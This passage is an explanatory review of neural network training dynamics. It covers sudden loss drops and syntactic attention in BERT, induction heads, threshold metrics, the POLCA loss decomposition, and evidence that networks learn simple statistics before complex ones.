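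In BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words, a larger drop in the loss coincides with changes in how the model handles grammar. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* describes three runs that trained the standard 12-layer version on Wikipedia and books. In all three, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model can tell which of two similar sentences is grammatical, jumped soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling.

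This order suggests that the heads support the grammatical ability, but both changes could also result from something else the network learned at the time. The same applies to induction heads. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a network might first learn to combine its layers, which would allow it to build induction heads and other circuits that use context. They also had data from only 15 points in training for their large models, so changes that happened at different times could look simultaneous. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, noted that researchers still understood relatively little about how induction heads emerge.

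### Could the score create the jump?

According to *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2023 that many apparently abrupt gains in ability come from scores with a threshold, such as accuracy. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy on each token rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, its score rises much more abruptly, from 0.1 to 3 to 35 percent.

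This objection could apply to the grammar results. BLiMP counts a pair of sentences as correct as soon as the grammatical one becomes slightly more probable, and the score for syntactic attention is also a share of correct answers. But *Sudden Drops in the Loss* reports that the changes remain when continuous measures replace the thresholded ones. The loss, which is also continuous, dropped at the same time.

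The evidence for induction heads is stronger on this point because context use is measured as the difference between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens, which involves no threshold. These positions are arbitrary, but Olsson and colleagues found that other choices gave the same result. Before the transition, the loss almost stopped improving beyond the 50th token, and afterwards it kept improving further into the passage. The eigenvalues in the vision experiments have no threshold either.

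Even a continuous score may stay constant while the underlying mechanism changes. The gain from context stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, but the model may still have been learning to use context. Its predictions at the 50th token kept improving, and keeping the same lead over a better baseline may require new circuits.

### Experiments that moved the change

To test whether induction heads cause the gain from context, Olsson and colleagues made them easier to build. An attention head compares the current token with a key vector for each earlier token. An induction head needs keys that also describe the token just before, and normally an earlier layer supplies this information. The modified network mixed each key with the preceding one:

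new key at position j = a k_j + (1 − a) k_(j−1)

where each head learned its own value of a between 0 and 1.

With this change, one-layer models also learned to use context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. A one-layer network has no layers to combine, so the gain does not require a general ability to combine layers. The change could still help other circuits that use neighbouring tokens, and Olsson and colleagues consider this evidence weak for large models.

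They also removed attention heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all of the gain from context came from induction heads. These removals show what a model uses at a given moment, but not that it had to learn induction heads to become able to use context.

The BERT experiments intervened in training by adding a term to the loss that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs per condition.

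| Attention between related words | Loss on missing words | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

With a constant penalty, neither the jump in syntactic attention nor the later jump in grammar appeared clearly. This is good evidence that the usual jump in grammar depends on these attention patterns. The final grammar score was still well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the network learned part of the grammar in other ways.

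The constant reward produced syntactic attention earlier and lowered the loss early in training, but the loss at 100,000 steps was the highest of the four. The reward encourages the same attention pattern even when a different one would predict the missing word better, so the poor result does not mean that learning the feature early is harmful.

The brief penalty avoids this problem because it ends before the comparison. It made the jump in syntactic attention earlier and larger, but the small advantage in loss faded with longer training. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* suggests that, while the penalty was active, the network learned other associations that later helped it acquire syntactic attention.

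A longer penalty delayed and weakened the jump until it disappeared. When the penalty stayed on throughout training, the loss dropped early, at about 6,000 steps, which the researchers attribute to an alternative strategy. Networks that had completed this early transition did not later acquire syntactic attention in the usual sudden way. The models were worst when the penalty was lifted during the transition.

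What a network learns first can therefore help or hinder what it learns later. In the theory of sparse targets, learning one feature strengthens the gradient for a later one, whereas in BERT, learning an alternative strategy can prevent a later jump. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* gives similar evidence from an artificial task, in which a transformer predicts sequences where each symbol depends on the one before. The transformer first uses the frequencies of single symbols and then switches abruptly to pairs, and the simpler solution appears to delay the switch.

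### Changes hidden in the average loss

Induction heads and syntactic attention affect enough words to show up in the total loss. To find changes that do not, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss in two ways, by example and by direction in weight space. For a small training interval, the change in an example's loss is approximately

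Σ over b of (slope of the example's loss along b) × (movement of the weights along b)

where the b are perpendicular directions. Their method, called POLCA, also adds a correction for curvature. It takes the directions in which the loss curves most sharply at various points in training, then groups examples whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested this on three-digit addition, an artificial task with known skills. They trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters and recorded its losses every 20 steps. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases that required carrying a 1. The highest share of outputs involving a carry in any group was 51 percent with this method and 97 percent with POLCA.

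POLCA groups each direction separately, which produces more groups and makes a high maximum more likely by chance. However, a group with 90 percent carries appeared along just the second direction, so the number of groups is unlikely to explain the whole result.

In a three-layer model with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions that lowered the average loss had at least one group of cases with a simple grammatical description. In one group, the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The losses of some groups changed suddenly along a single direction while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth.

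The loss along one direction can drop suddenly without the model getting better at a prediction. If the contribution from one direction falls by 0.2 while that from another rises by 0.2, the example's loss does not change. In one Wikipedia case, the loss along a single direction fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar phrases in lists. The model may have been separating two constructions that it had previously treated alike.

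Kangaslahti and colleagues also discarded tokens whose loss rose along a direction, about half the tokens per direction on average, so the remaining examples favour falling curves. They timed each breakthrough at the point where a curve's slope changes most. Even a gradual curve has such a point, so the timing alone does not establish that a change was abrupt. By this measure, 36 percent of the POLCA groups in the addition task had a breakthrough after the total loss had flattened.

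The method supports the idea that an average can hide structured changes, but it does not test what causes them. A direct test would block movement along one of the directions during training and check whether only the corresponding group fails to improve.

### Simple statistics come before complex ones

Other studies examine what information a network uses at each stage of training. An image dataset has average pixel values, covariances that measure which pixels vary together, and more complex patterns that involve three or more pixels. If networks learn these in this order, a network early in training should respond to changes in the averages and covariances but not to changes in the more complex patterns.

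Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this by editing images. To give airplane images the same mean and covariances as frog images, they subtracted the average airplane, applied a linear transformation to match the covariances, and added the average frog. They chose the transformation that changed the pixel values as little as possible. A person can still recognize the original object after some edits of this kind. For example, an image of a dog still looked like a dog after a mild edit that mostly changed its average colours to those of a goldfish.

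The networks had trained only on real images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After about 1,000 of the 65,000 training steps, the ConvNeXt networks assigned more than 40 percent of the edited images to the new class. Random guessing would assign 10 percent to that class, and a network that ignored the edit would assign fewer because it would recognize the original object. Later in training, the networks relied less on the edited statistics, and the share often fell below 10 percent.

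In a second test, Belrose and colleagues generated images that matched the simple statistics of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. The CIFAR-10 versions looked nothing like their classes to a person, but networks early in training could often classify them correctly. Accuracy peaked earlier in training for images that preserved only the statistics of single pixels than for images that also preserved covariances. The first test shows that simple statistics affect the network's output, and the second shows that they can be sufficient to determine it.

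For text, the simplest statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, followed by those of pairs. Belrose and colleagues generated random text that matched one or the other, and measured the loss of the Pythia language models on it throughout training. The loss reached its first minimum earlier on text that matched only the token frequencies than on text that matched the pair frequencies. Both minima came between about 64 and 256 training steps. The order was the same in models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and the random seed made little difference.

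The losses on the random text then rose until about step 1,000, probably because the models had begun to expect patterns that it did not contain. The losses later fell again, especially in larger models. By then, the loss was lower on later tokens, which suggests that the models had learned to infer the text's statistics from the context. A network can therefore stop relying on one kind of information as it learns another.

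In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) extended the test to larger groups of tokens. Counting all such groups is impractical, so they trained simplified transformers whose depth limits how many tokens can interact. Models with two, four and six layers capture interactions among up to 3, 9 and 33 tokens. The researchers used these models to rewrite ordinary passages, producing copies with limited structure.

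A small BERT trained on children's stories had almost the same loss on all the copies until about 6,000 steps, so up to then it had not benefited from the more complex interactions. Its loss on the three-token copy changed little after 10,000 to 30,000 steps. On the nine-token copy the loss levelled off after about 30,000 steps, and on the 33-token copy it was still falling at 100,000. A small GPT model showed the same order, although its total loss fell smoothly in a single decay.

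The sampling method may leave traces of the original passages in the copies, and the copies could differ in difficulty for reasons other than the size of their interactions. Even so, it is hard to explain why the curves overlap at first and separate later if the network learned interactions of every size at the same rate.

A network can learn simple statistics before complex ones without its loss forming a staircase. When Rende and colleagues trained a simplified transformer on artificial data with interactions among four tokens, its loss had distinct plateaus at the best two-token and three-token solutions. In natural text, interactions of each size vary in strength, so a network can start learning larger interactions before it has finished learning smaller ones. The results agree with the theory that simple statistics give stronger early gradients, but they do not show the separate waits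 that the theory predicts for a single sparse feature.

Which features are simple also depends on the model. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found that language models learned parts of speech before topics, whereas the strongest directions in Karkada and colleagues' word2vec embeddings corresponded to topics. One likely reason is that word2vec only predicts which words appear near each other and largely ignores their order, which makes topics easier to learn than grammar.

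### One direction, one mechanism or one concept

Whether networks learn features one at a time depends on what counts as a feature. In the vision and word-embedding models, each step adds a mathematical direction. In the theory, these directions are perpendicular to one another, but they need not correspond to human concepts.

Karkada and colleagues studied differences between word vectors, such as "man" minus "woman" and "king" minus "queen". If the model represents gender as a single direction, these differences should be nearly equal. They found that a concept like gender is usually spread over a handful of the learned directions. As the model adds directions in successive steps, the shared part of the differences at first becomes clearer, but later additions mostly contribute noise and make the concept less distinct.

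In language models, a step often corresponds to a mechanism that serves many purposes. An induction head, for example, improves the prediction of repeated names, phrases and random sequences at the same time. The attention patterns in BERT affect many grammatical rules, so a jump in the average grammar score could reflect one new mechanism or several that arrived close together. The penalty experiment shows that the jump depends on syntactic attention as a whole, but it does not separate the effects of individual heads or rules.

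The strongest support for learning one feature at a time comes from simplified word embeddings and from vision networks with small starting weights. With ordinary settings, the vision results are more consistent with learning small groups of directions together. Sparse checkpoints also limit the evidence from large language models. Kangaslahti and colleagues recorded 500 checkpoints in 10,000 steps for a small model, while Olsson and colleagues had 15 for their large models in the whole analysis. Two features learned between consecutive checkpoints will appear to arrive together, even if one came well before the other.
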